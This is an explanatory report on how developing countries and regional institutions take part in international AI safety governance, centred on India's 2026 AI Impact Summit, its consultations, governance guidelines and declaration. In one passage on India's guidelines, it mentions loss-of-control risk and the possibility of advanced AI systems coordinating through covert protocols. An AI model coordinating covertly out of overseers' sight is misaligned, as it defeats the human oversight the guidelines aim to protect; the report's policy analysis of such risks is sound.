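# How the Global South and regional institutions shape AI safety policy

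## The countries, institutions and summits involved

International AI governance is the loose collection of principles, declarations and meetings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most governments have had little part in it. In 2024, the United Nations counted seven major AI governance initiatives. Seven of its 193 member states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

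*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) tracks which countries joined a sample of international AI initiatives between 2019 and mid-2024. It is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The sample covers the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) joined all of these initiatives. Outside the G7, only 24 states joined three or more, and another 44 joined one or two.

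The experts also broke the absentees down by the UN's regional groups (the percentages follow from their counts):

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

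The finding that only seven countries joined all the sampled initiatives deserves less weight than it usually gets, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, which limits the possible total to seven. The count of 118 countries that joined none deserves more weight, since a single endorsement was enough to take a government off that list.

However, the experts excluded UN initiatives, namely UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. They also excluded regional work and gave no credit for membership of the African Union or the European Union alone, so an African government that had spent years on a continental AI strategy could still score zero. The count also stops before the summits in Paris and New Delhi, and the experts expected their analysis to be out of date within months. A year later, the United Nations' *High-level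 Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept note for diplomats, repeated the number without its date or sample. The number is best read as a count of endorsements as of mid-2024, and endorsements are a poor guide to who shaped the texts.

### The Global South and the major AI powers

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, considered as a political group. Some writers prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses that term for countries in the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities.

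The major AI powers are the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. All other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, share the remaining 10% or so. *Governance Gaps* (Igarapé Institute, 2025), a Brazilian review of AI policy worldwide, warns that the spread of AI could concentrate power in a few countries and technology firms.

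Several countries fit these labels badly. India speaks for developing countries but also has serious AI capabilities. Singapore is rich, runs an AI safety institute and publishes governance frameworks that other governments read. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money to spend on AI that most African countries lack. China is a major AI power that also presents itself as part of the developing world. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, the organisers planned three speeches on AI and growth in the Global South, and the three speakers listed after the opening remarks came from Bhutan, the United Arab Emirates and China. Success for India or Singapore is therefore weak evidence that countries such as Malawi or Fiji have gained influence.

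### Agendas and summits

A policy agenda is the list of problems that one or more governments agree to work on. Officials settle it before anyone writes a rule, and a problem left off the list will probably not get one. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named several subjects that matter to particular regions and that the major initiatives had mostly neglected, including access to computing power, control over training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. Tanner and colleagues report that, in consultations for the UN dialogue, most groups other than governments put safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, institutions, data and computing power that AI requires.

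Governments have set a common agenda for the most advanced AI mainly through a series of summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration. South Korea and Britain ran the second in Seoul in 2024, where 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, which drew delegates from more than 100 countries. Around 60 governments and regional bodies signed its final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in 2026, also drew more than 100 countries and ended with the New Delhi Declaration. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) lists the participation of developing countries among the themes that the Swiss government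 wants to stress.

The summits' changes of name reflected changes in substance. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay by a Singapore-based law professor, writes that many attendees found the Paris meeting closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI. Hosts can change the series this much because nobody else runs it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo from just before Paris, describe an improvised sequence of meetings with no permanent secretariat, in which each host shapes the agenda to suit itself. This gives governments outside the usual circle an opening, because hosting one summit is enough to change the list of topics, although the next host can change it back.

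### AI safety institutes and their network

The summits also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States were among the first. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, and four German cities are competing to host it (Wählisch, 2026). In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch thinks the more important open questions are its mandate, its relations with other agencies, and what happens once its researchers find a serious risk.

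In November 2024 several of these bodies formed an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands have none. India and China are not members. This network, too, has dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

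Membership matters because the network has started to write down how to test a model properly. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, announces the first guidance document. The guidance is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out everything a model can do. If evaluators elsewhere adopt it, the network's ten members will have decided much of what counts as a sound test. Small members can still contribute, as Singapore's institute did by writing the network's paper on how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them.

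### The route from consultation to institution

If a university in the Caribbean or a regional body in Africa wants governments to take up a problem, its proposal usually has to pass through five steps. Real proposals skip some steps or take them in a different order, and they can fail at any point.

1. Consultation. A summit host or a UN office asks outsiders for their views, in writing or at meetings. The organiser chooses whom to ask and what to ask them, and afterwards somebody has to boil the answers down. The UN dialogue alone drew over 1,500 written submissions in six months. A concern that only one or two of them raise has poor odds of surviving the summary.

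2. Working group. Officials and experts take one theme each and prepare the summit's documents on it. A problem that falls under no theme has no group to carry it. Staffing is the other obstacle, since a small ministry may have one or two people for all of digital policy and cannot send them to every group.

3. Draft. A few people hold the pen, and much depends on who they are. Okolo and Raji object to the habit of inviting Global Majority countries to the sidelines of a meeting, or asking them to sign a text after others have drafted it. Being in on the drafting does not settle matters either. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, and as of July 2025 none of them had signed it.

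4. Declaration. Governments bargain over the final wording, and a precise request tends to come out as a general one, because vague language is easier for everybody to accept. This step belongs to states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that they keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation even in processes that are open to companies and civil society. A university therefore needs a government that will spend its own negotiating time on the university's sentence.

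5. Lasting institution. Summit declarations bind nobody, so the proposal needs something that outlives the meeting, such as a fund, an office or a network with staff. Here the usual causes of death are money and mandate. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI put the need for AI capacity-building at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies, and found no global fund with the scale or mandate to meet it. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, recalls that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit in September 2024 there was no appetite for anything ambitious, "and even less money". The UN dialogue itself, which in 2026 gave many governments their first seat at such a table, has a mandate for only one more session.

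A proposal that passes all five steps still reaches only governments. Chesterman points out that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), including what to build, with which safeguards, and when to release it.

### Arguments for and against wider participation

Fairness is the simplest reason to include more countries. AI affects people everywhere, so their governments should have some say in the rules. Few people dispute this in principle, but it doesn't settle how to run a negotiation among 193 states.

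Local knowledge is a more practical reason to include Global South countries. Okolo and Raji describe AI systems trained mostly on Western data, which often fail in places with different conditions, infrastructure and customs. The people who see those failures first are mostly absent when governments decide which harms to study. The UN experts' own survey also supports including them, as respondents from the Western group saw AI's risks differently from everyone else.

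The third argument is that rules adopted by only a few countries do not work. Developers can move to a permissive country, incidents cross borders, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held that red lines (outright bans on certain uses) would be enforceable only with worldwide support. The body noted in a footnote that the cost of a given AI system keeps falling, while the cost of the most advanced systems keeps rising. Falling costs strengthen the case for broad rules, because more and more countries will be able to run systems that were once rare. Rising costs for the most advanced systems weaken it, because only a few countries can build the newest and possibly most dangerous ones.

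The main counter-argument is that small groups of capable states agree faster. Velasco and colleagues argue that a universal forum would be more complex, lose focus and struggle to reach agreement. They credit the first two summits with results that include safety commitments from leading AI companies. They propose a core group to handle the governance of advanced AI and a wider circle of invited countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Their suggested core has fifteen countries and the European Union. It includes India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. The leading AI companies would also get a place, possibly as observers. The memo calls for the summit series to reflect the needs of the Global South, but its design would leave most of the Global South in the wider circle, outside the negotiations on the most advanced models.

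The distribution of computing power strongly supports the argument for small groups, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover around nine-tenths of the largest machines. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began talks in September 2026. Even the UN experts conceded that selective membership is understandable at an early stage. But a small group can act quickly only if its members want to agree, and in Paris the United States and Britain held back. The major AI powers also do not all favour small groups. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a report from a largely Chinese group of experts, calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

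Much of the disagreement seems to come from treating different jobs as one. Deciding what a developer must test before releasing a frontier model mostly requires the few governments with power over such developers, while finding out how the model behaves in Yoruba, or how it affects an election in a small country, requires people in the places where it is used. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* offers a way to keep both, with several centres of governance working in parallel so that if one fails, the others can continue. This arrangement suits governments with large foreign ministries better than those with small ones, because it would give them even more meetings to staff.

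## India: state conferences and university meetings before the 2026 summit

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series to be held in a developing country. In the months before it, Indian ministries, state governments, universities and think tanks held more than thirty meetings to gather ideas, in places as far apart as Shillong and Buenos Aires. India also had a new national policy on AI and, at least formally, a safety institute. The same few people appear in much of this work, especially one professor in Chennai, and their positions seem to have mattered more than the number of meetings.

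### The AI Governance Guidelines

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the national policy. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released it on 5 November 2025. The process began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. The group handed AI governance to a subcommittee, which wrote a draft that MeitY opened to public comment in January 2025. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. In July it appointed a second committee to review them and write the final text.

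Academics had little part in the drafting apart from the committee's chairman, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras in Chennai, who led it. IIT Madras is one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's best-known public engineering universities. Ravindran was the only one of the committee's eleven members whose listed post was at a university. Five were officials, and two were fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The others were a partner in a law firm, a co-founder of the software industry think tank iSPIRT, and Kalika Bali, who is listed by the committee as an adviser to the government's AI programme and by MeitY (2025) as a researcher at Microsoft.

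Three of the eleven (Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT) had also sat on the subcommittee behind the January draft, so they were reviewing comments on their own work. This is common in government and saves time, but it makes it more important to know what the comments changed. The final text differs significantly from the draft, but it contains no list of the changes or of the submissions that led to them. The most visible addition is a set of seven guiding principles, which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance rather than from the submissions. A committee of India's central bank published that report in August 2025, long after the draft had gone out for comment.

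The committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It argued that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can deal with many of the risks, and that voluntary measures should come first, with regulators making some of them binding later. One of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal. Much of this was already in the committee's terms of reference, which called for a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks, and for guidelines that would help Indian firms compete. Any public comment asking for strict licensing therefore conflicted with the committee's mandate as well as its draft.

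*India AI Governance Guidelines* still covers safety at some length. The committee sorted the risks into six classes: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. To guard against loss of control, it recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to step in, as in high-speed trading. It also raised the possibility that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. But it told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, so a developer could release a frontier model in India without outside testing.

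Two proposals are more specific to India. The first is a national database of AI incidents, fed by local databases, to which companies could report their own failures without fear of penalties. Policymakers would use it to build a risk framework from harms that had already occurred in India. This approach is reasonable for identifying deepfakes and biased hiring tools but poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

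The second proposal treats resources as part of safety. The committee pointed out that developers need representative Indian test data to check whether a system treats Indians fairly, and computing power to run safety tests. If that is right, some capacity-building is safety work, and the two camps in the UN consultations, one for capacity-building and one for safety, disagree less than they seem to. The argument doesn't cover all capacity-building, since most of the infrastructure chapter is about getting more people to use AI.

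Academics would have a limited role in the institutions the committee proposed. An AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would set policy. Outside experts would sit on a separate committee that briefs the group. The action plan lists short-, medium- and long-term work but sets no dates.

The government may already be moving away from relying on existing law. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

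### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India announced its safety institute in January 2025. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that it had consulted people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model in which universities and companies do the research, with a small centre inside IndiaAI, the MeitY agency that runs the national AI programme. The British institute, by contrast, employs its own researchers.

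One of the two ways work reaches the universities is a competition for projects. IndiaAI publishes a list of themes, institutions send in proposals, and a committee picks the winners. The first round funded eight projects, on subjects such as machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned), bias and algorithm auditing. The second round opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals, of which the committee chose five, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

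Three of the five projects are about deepfakes. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras share one, IIT Mandi is working on another with the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, and IIT Kharagpur is building a system that detects cloned voices in real time. The fourth project measures gender bias in language models for agriculture. The fifth is a penetration-testing tool for generative AI, which attacks a system to find its weak points. MeitY filed none of the five under watermarking or risk assessment, two of the themes it had advertised.

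Organisations can also take part as partners. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, research bodies, companies and start-ups to submit one proposal each, and it later extended the deadline to July. Each partner sets up a "cell" at its own expense or with a grant. The institute then assigns the cell's work, taking into account its expertise and the areas it offered to cover. A university can therefore influence the programme through its application, but Indian researchers have much more say over the findings than over the choice of topics.

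It is still hard to tell how much of the AI Safety Institute exists. MeitY's top civil servant wrote in November 2025 that the government had already set it up. Three months later, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, listed it among the new bodies that the committee had recommended establishing. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as connecting universities, start-ups, industry and ministries. In October, a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that others would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world.

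A few days after that, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained about the lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Benchmarks had been in the institute's mandate since at least May 2025, and Vatsa's university has a share in one of the institute's five newer projects. On this evidence, India's institute is a research funding programme. Ravindran's committee also wanted India to have a seat in the international network of safety institutes, but India does not have one.

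### The regional conferences

To prepare for the summit, India planned eight regional conferences between October 2025 and January 2026. Digital India's *Regional AI Conference at Shillong*, a notice in a government events calendar, lists them in Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Kerala and Telangana. State governments would run them with central ministries and either an IIT or an Indian Institute of Management (IIM). The aim was to base India's national ambitions on regional priorities.

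The timetable slipped, and the first conference took place on 3 December 2025 in Shillong, the capital of Meghalaya. The government's calendar dates it to 13 December, which would make it the second, after the Gujarat conference that was due on 11 December according to Digital India's *Regional AI Conference at Gandhinagar*. By the time of the Shillong conference, the news agency ANI was counting seven conferences in the series, in a report on Asianet Newsable (2025). It is unclear how many of the eight went ahead, and Shillong's results are the easiest to trace.

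Meghalaya is a hill state of 3.8 million people in India's far north-east. Its government and IIM Shillong organised the conference with MeitY and IndiaAI. More than 700 delegates came, and the theme was AI for citizen empowerment. IndiaAI had announced in advance two panels, one on climate resilience and one on effective governance for "safer and equitable" societies, along with a session by its own staff, an exhibition and workshops. The chief minister, Conrad Sangma, was to chair a round table with investors. The organisers said one purpose of the day was to promote Meghalaya to technology companies for its incentives, English-speaking workforce and pleasant climate. They also invited the other north-eastern states, none of which had a conference of its own.

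The day produced five announcements:

- a hackathon to train language models in Khasi and Garo, the state's two main indigenous languages
- a second hackathon for young people in the north-east
- a programme in which students, start-ups and government departments develop digital services together
- an agreement with IndiaAI for two data and AI laboratories
- an agreement with a technology incubator for a branch in Shillong

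Very little of this concerned AI safety. The "safer" in the second panel's title referred to society, and neither panel was about how to test models or what to do when they fail. Sudeep Shrivastava, a senior MeitY official, mentioned responsible AI in a sentence about the state's IT initiatives. All five announcements brought something to Meghalaya, but ANI reported no recommendation from Meghalaya to the summit. The state did well to get two laboratories out of a one-day event, but the conference did almost nothing to find out what people in Shillong wanted from an international agreement on AI.

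### The working groups and their meetings at IITs

Formal input to the summit came through seven working groups, each with an Indian chair and co-chairs from other countries. Their themes were human capital, social inclusion, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic development, and safe and trusted AI. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley and was now one theme of seven, though it had its own group, chaired by Ravindran.

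On 11 December 2025 the group held an official event at his university, organised with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. CeRAI's advance programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, listed two topics for discussion. The first was an "AI Safety Commons", an open collection of datasets, benchmarks, testing tools and governance protocols, aimed mainly at developing countries. The second was how such countries could put principles for governing AI into practice, with India's new guidelines as the main example. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, was to give the keynote on the commons, and Yoichi Iida, the group's Japanese co-chair, was to give the afternoon keynote.

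A public panel on the commons was scheduled for the morning, while about twenty invited people discussed the governance guidelines behind closed doors. After lunch, there would be a public panel on the guidelines and a closed round table on the commons. The public could therefore hear both subjects discussed, but not attend either of the meetings where the work was to happen. Officials speak more freely in closed meetings, which is a decent reason to hold them. But the organisers promised only "shared insights and collaborative directions" from the day, so outsiders have no way to compare what the closed meetings recommended with what governments later accepted.

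Both panels had the Global South in their titles, but none of the eleven people in the provisional line-up came from an institution in a developing country other than India. Two were from Microsoft, three from Indian universities, and one each from Anthropic, Infosys, Wipro, the British AI Security Institute, an industry body for frontier developers and an Indian research group. Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI, the lead writer of the guidelines, moderated the guidelines panel.

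Even so, this meeting probably had better prospects than any other in the Indian programme. Its proposal was concrete and fell squarely within the theme of one working group, whose head hosted the meeting. Two months later, the summit's results included a Trusted AI Commons much like what the meeting had proposed. Having a professor who chairs the relevant group is a very good way for a university to put an item on an international agenda, but it is hard to copy, and in this case it depended on the Indian government choosing that professor.

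The human capital group met at IIT Guwahati, in the north-eastern state of Assam, on 5 and 6 January 2026. T. G. Sitharam, a former head of India's regulator for technical education, chaired the meeting, and MeitY, IndiaAI and the Assam government co-hosted it. According to MeitY's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* (2026), the premise was that AI should be a public utility. The agenda covered schools, gender, translation between Indian languages and worker retraining.

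Several speakers were more worried than the official tone of MeitY's (2026) summary of the first day suggests. Syedain Abbasi, a senior Assam official, said that the concentration of AI in a few global companies threatened the outsourcing industry, which supports much of India's IT employment. He asked for Indian computing capacity, cooperation between the state and business, and training suited to people's level of education. His colleague K. S. Gopinath Narayan wanted policy to favour tools that help workers over tools that replace them. Gautam Barua, a former director of the institute, proposed AI systems for particular trades to make ordinary workers more competent, and social protection for those who lose their jobs. A panel on women's employment discussed the automation of entry-level jobs, wage gaps and unequal access to training.

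These are real concerns, and a summit on frontier AI run from London or San Francisco would probably have given them less time. It is harder to trace what happened to them after the meeting. The second day was to end with a set of recommendations. A joint director of IndiaAI said the results would directly inform the global discussions at the summit, and MeitY wrote in the same press release that they would feed into national policy. Most of the requests are better suited to national policy, since other governments can't do much about how India trains its outsourcing workers, and Indian computing capacity is a matter for India's budget. Before a summit could take up the proposals, someone needed to rewrite them so that a Kenyan or Brazilian minister could also sign them.

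### Recognised events abroad

India also recognised meetings in other countries as pre-summit events, meaning that they counted officially as part of the preparation. Several came from a partnership between the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, NGOs, academics and investors concerned with human rights online, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Global Network Initiative lists six. India formally recognised three of them:

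- a session at the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires, inside a longer workshop on freedom of expression
- a consultation in Cape Town, at a conference on digital public infrastructure
- a full day in New Delhi on putting AI safety into practice, with a focus on the Global South

The others, which the organisers do not describe as recognised, were in Oslo, Barcelona and Geneva.

Another Geneva meeting, on 17 November 2025, had more diplomatic backing. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, held this pre-summit event at the UN with two Indian research groups and the support of India's mission there. The time and place were well chosen, because a UN commission on science and technology was meeting in Geneva that day and diplomats from many poor countries were already there. The agenda was ambitious for one hour. *Advancing Innovation for Equitable AI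 Access*, the South Centre's concept note, lists a keynote, an interactive panel and four broad questions, on subjects from accountable AI in emerging economies to South-South cooperation. A summary report for the summit was to follow.

Recognition took India little effort to give. It helped small organisations in cities such as Buenos Aires or Cape Town attract speakers, and allowed the summit hosts to say they had consulted people around the world. Judging by the organisers' own descriptions, it did not include a right to comment on a draft or a promise of a reply.

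Almost all the organisers and backers of these meetings also had strong ties to India. An Indian university centre co-organised all three recognised events above, and India's mission supported the South Centre's event. Participants in Buenos Aires could put their views to the summit, but mainly through a Delhi organisation that had chosen the subject.

### ORF's 22 events

The largest single programme belonged to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Between August 2025 and January 2026 it held 22 events with various partners. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, give the place of each one, which makes it possible to see who was within reach:

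| Place | Events |
| --- | --- |
| India | 8 |
| Europe and the United States | 7 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Gulf states | 3 |
| Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and the Pacific | 0 |

ORF held more events in Europe and the United States than in Africa, though events in New York and Geneva can reach diplomats from small countries. A claim to have heard from the Global South would also require input from Latin America and Southeast Asia.

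Yadav and colleagues sort the discussions into seven themes: development in the Global South; inclusion in health, education and gender; skills; governance and trust; energy and water; digital public infrastructure; and international partnerships. Under several themes, participants complained that poor countries supply the AI industry with data and customers but get little say in return. Some meetings turned this complaint into proposals. Participants in Cairo asked for a global fund for AI infrastructure and another for multilingual AI. A round table in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks monitor risks to the financial system. The Johannesburg proposal is more interesting for safety because the institution it describes has a recognisable function.

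Discussion of safety in the narrower sense was mainly about security. A meeting in New Delhi covered the military and civilian uses of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and included a call for early-warning systems. In Geneva, speakers discussed AI agents in cyberattacks and the weaknesses that abandoned agents leave in connected systems. A workshop in Cape Town had "Safe AI Adoption" in its title, but the discussion points ORF lists are about use cases, value creation and sources of friction. Speakers at several events warned against copying other countries' rules wholesale. The first of ORF's seven recommendations is to govern AI through trust and resilience rather than rely on fixed compliance rules alone.

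The organisers wrote these summaries themselves, describing a "resounding agreement" at one point and an "emphatic" one at another without recording who dissented. Some of the conclusions are very close to Indian government policy. Yadav and colleagues recommend that other developing countries adopt India's digital public infrastructure (shared public systems for identity, payments and data), and that India become the world's testing ground for uses of AI instead of competing in a frontier race "it need not win". India's foreign ministry, its embassy in Paris or its mission in Geneva was a partner in four of the events. The conclusions may still be right, but the report is much better evidence of what India's policy community wanted from the summit than of what Egypt or South Africa wanted. The proposals from Cairo and Johannesburg are a possible exception, because they are specific enough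 to sound like requests from people there.

### The missing way into the draft

ORF expected its findings to contribute to the leaders' declaration, and the South Centre and the Guwahati organisers had similar hopes for the summit's outcomes. They used similar verbs, "inform" or "feed into", but did not explain how this would happen. The timing also made influence less likely, because diplomats rarely accept new ideas for a text so close to a summit. ORF held its last event on 29 January and published its report in February, the month of the summit. The Global Network Initiative and its partner combined the lessons from their meetings in one document, to be discussed at a convening on 17 February, two days before the summit's main sessions were due to begin.

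After the summit, the two organisations set out what they thought was missing. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* credits New Delhi with involving a wider and more varied group of participants. The partners themselves had brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to the city. The paper's main recommendation is a structured way for outsiders to help set the agenda and draft the outcome, such as steering committees or expert advisory groups. It also recommends a published timetable of consultations, a public collection of written submissions, and summaries of how the submissions affected the final decisions. The paper also proposes travel funding and help with visas, which may matter more than the rest to a small NGO in Lusaka.

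India's organisers could answer that they did much of this. They had working groups with foreign co-chairs, they recognised events run by critics of governments, and the public could register for the day in Chennai. MeitY had gone further with its domestic guidelines, which had a published draft, a comment period and a committee to read the comments. Neither process included an explanation of what the comments changed, though that would have been the easiest step. For the guidelines, one official could have written it, at least for the main points in the 2,500 submissions.

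The organisers do not appear to have replied in public. Business Standard reported that Shrivastava, by then chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, also called for wider consultation in October 2026, but he was arguing that India should be part of the talks on AI safety rules. Requests to contribute to the drafting now go mainly to Switzerland, which will host the next summit.

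## The New Delhi summit: what became of the input

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and drew around 600,000 people, including 22 heads of state or government. Its main product was the AI Impact Summit Declaration, a non-binding text of roughly 900 words. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed it, and it has more government endorsements than any earlier declaration in the series.

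Reports differ on how many endorsed the summit's declaration because governments kept joining after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the first count, from 21 February, of 86 countries and two international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade posted a list with 87 countries in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The final list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which brings the total to 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total had reached 92 by 30 April, when *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, mistakenly cited it as the number of countries and so counted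 the two organisations twice.

Sorting the 90 countries by UN regional group allows a comparison with the UN experts' count from mid-2024, which covered seven earlier initiatives:

| UN regional group | Member states | Joined at least one of the seven by mid-2024 | Endorsed the New Delhi text | Share endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 25 | 86% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 16 | 70% |
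| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 | 39% |
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 12 | 22% |

Twice as many African states endorsed the New Delhi text as had joined the seven earlier initiatives combined, and the number from Asia and the Pacific more than doubled. But more than three-quarters of African states did not endorse it, including Nigeria and South Africa. Neither did Argentina, Malaysia or Pakistan, and Fiji is the only Pacific island state on the list. The African Union Commission, which had backed the Paris statement, did not endorse this one. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, a commentary from a policy research institute, puts the Global South's share of the signatories at 75%. The list does not support that figure. Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific together account for 49 of the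 90 countries, or 54%, even with Japan and South Korea included.

### The draft of 10 February

Governments had settled the wording well before their leaders arrived. On 10 February the secretariat of the EU Council, where the member states' governments meet, sent national officials a draft marked "revised". The draft, in Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text except for a blank for the number of countries, an empty list of endorsers and some minor errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation.

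| Part | Main point | Voluntary output attached to it | Changes after 10 February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble | AI's benefits should reach everyone; respect for national sovereignty | None | Blank removed, language corrected |
| Democratizing AI Resources | AI resources should be affordable and accessible | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | None |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Open-source and other accessible AI can help useful applications spread | Global AI Impact Commons | None |
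| Secure and Trusted AI | Security and trust matter for AI's benefits | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | None |
| Science | Researchers in more countries need AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | One comma |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Countries should work together on adoption | A platform for exchanging knowledge | None |
| Human Capital | People need AI skills and training | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | None |
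| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI systems should use less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | None |
| Conclusion | Cooperation should continue | None | None |

The seven parts between the preamble and the conclusion match the seven working groups. Nearly all begin with a general statement and then mention what the group produced. The governments mostly "take note" of these products, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge that the products exist without promising anything about them. For the Trusted AI Commons and the energy principles, they use the slightly warmer "recognize".

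So to influence the declaration, a proposal had to reach a working group early enough to become one of the group's documents. Anyone who brought an idea to New Delhi that week was too late. The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner, for example, were to discuss their combined lessons a week after the draft was circulated. Outsiders may have had more influence on earlier versions. The word "revised" implies at least one existed, but none seems to be public.

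### Secure and Trusted AI

The declaration's part on safety is three sentences long and does not contain the word "safety". The working group behind it was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration uses "Secure" in place of "Safe".

Governments tie secure, trustworthy and robust AI to public trust and economic benefit in the opening sentence. All of the policy is in the second sentence, where they note that they need a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The final sentence is about the Trusted AI Commons.

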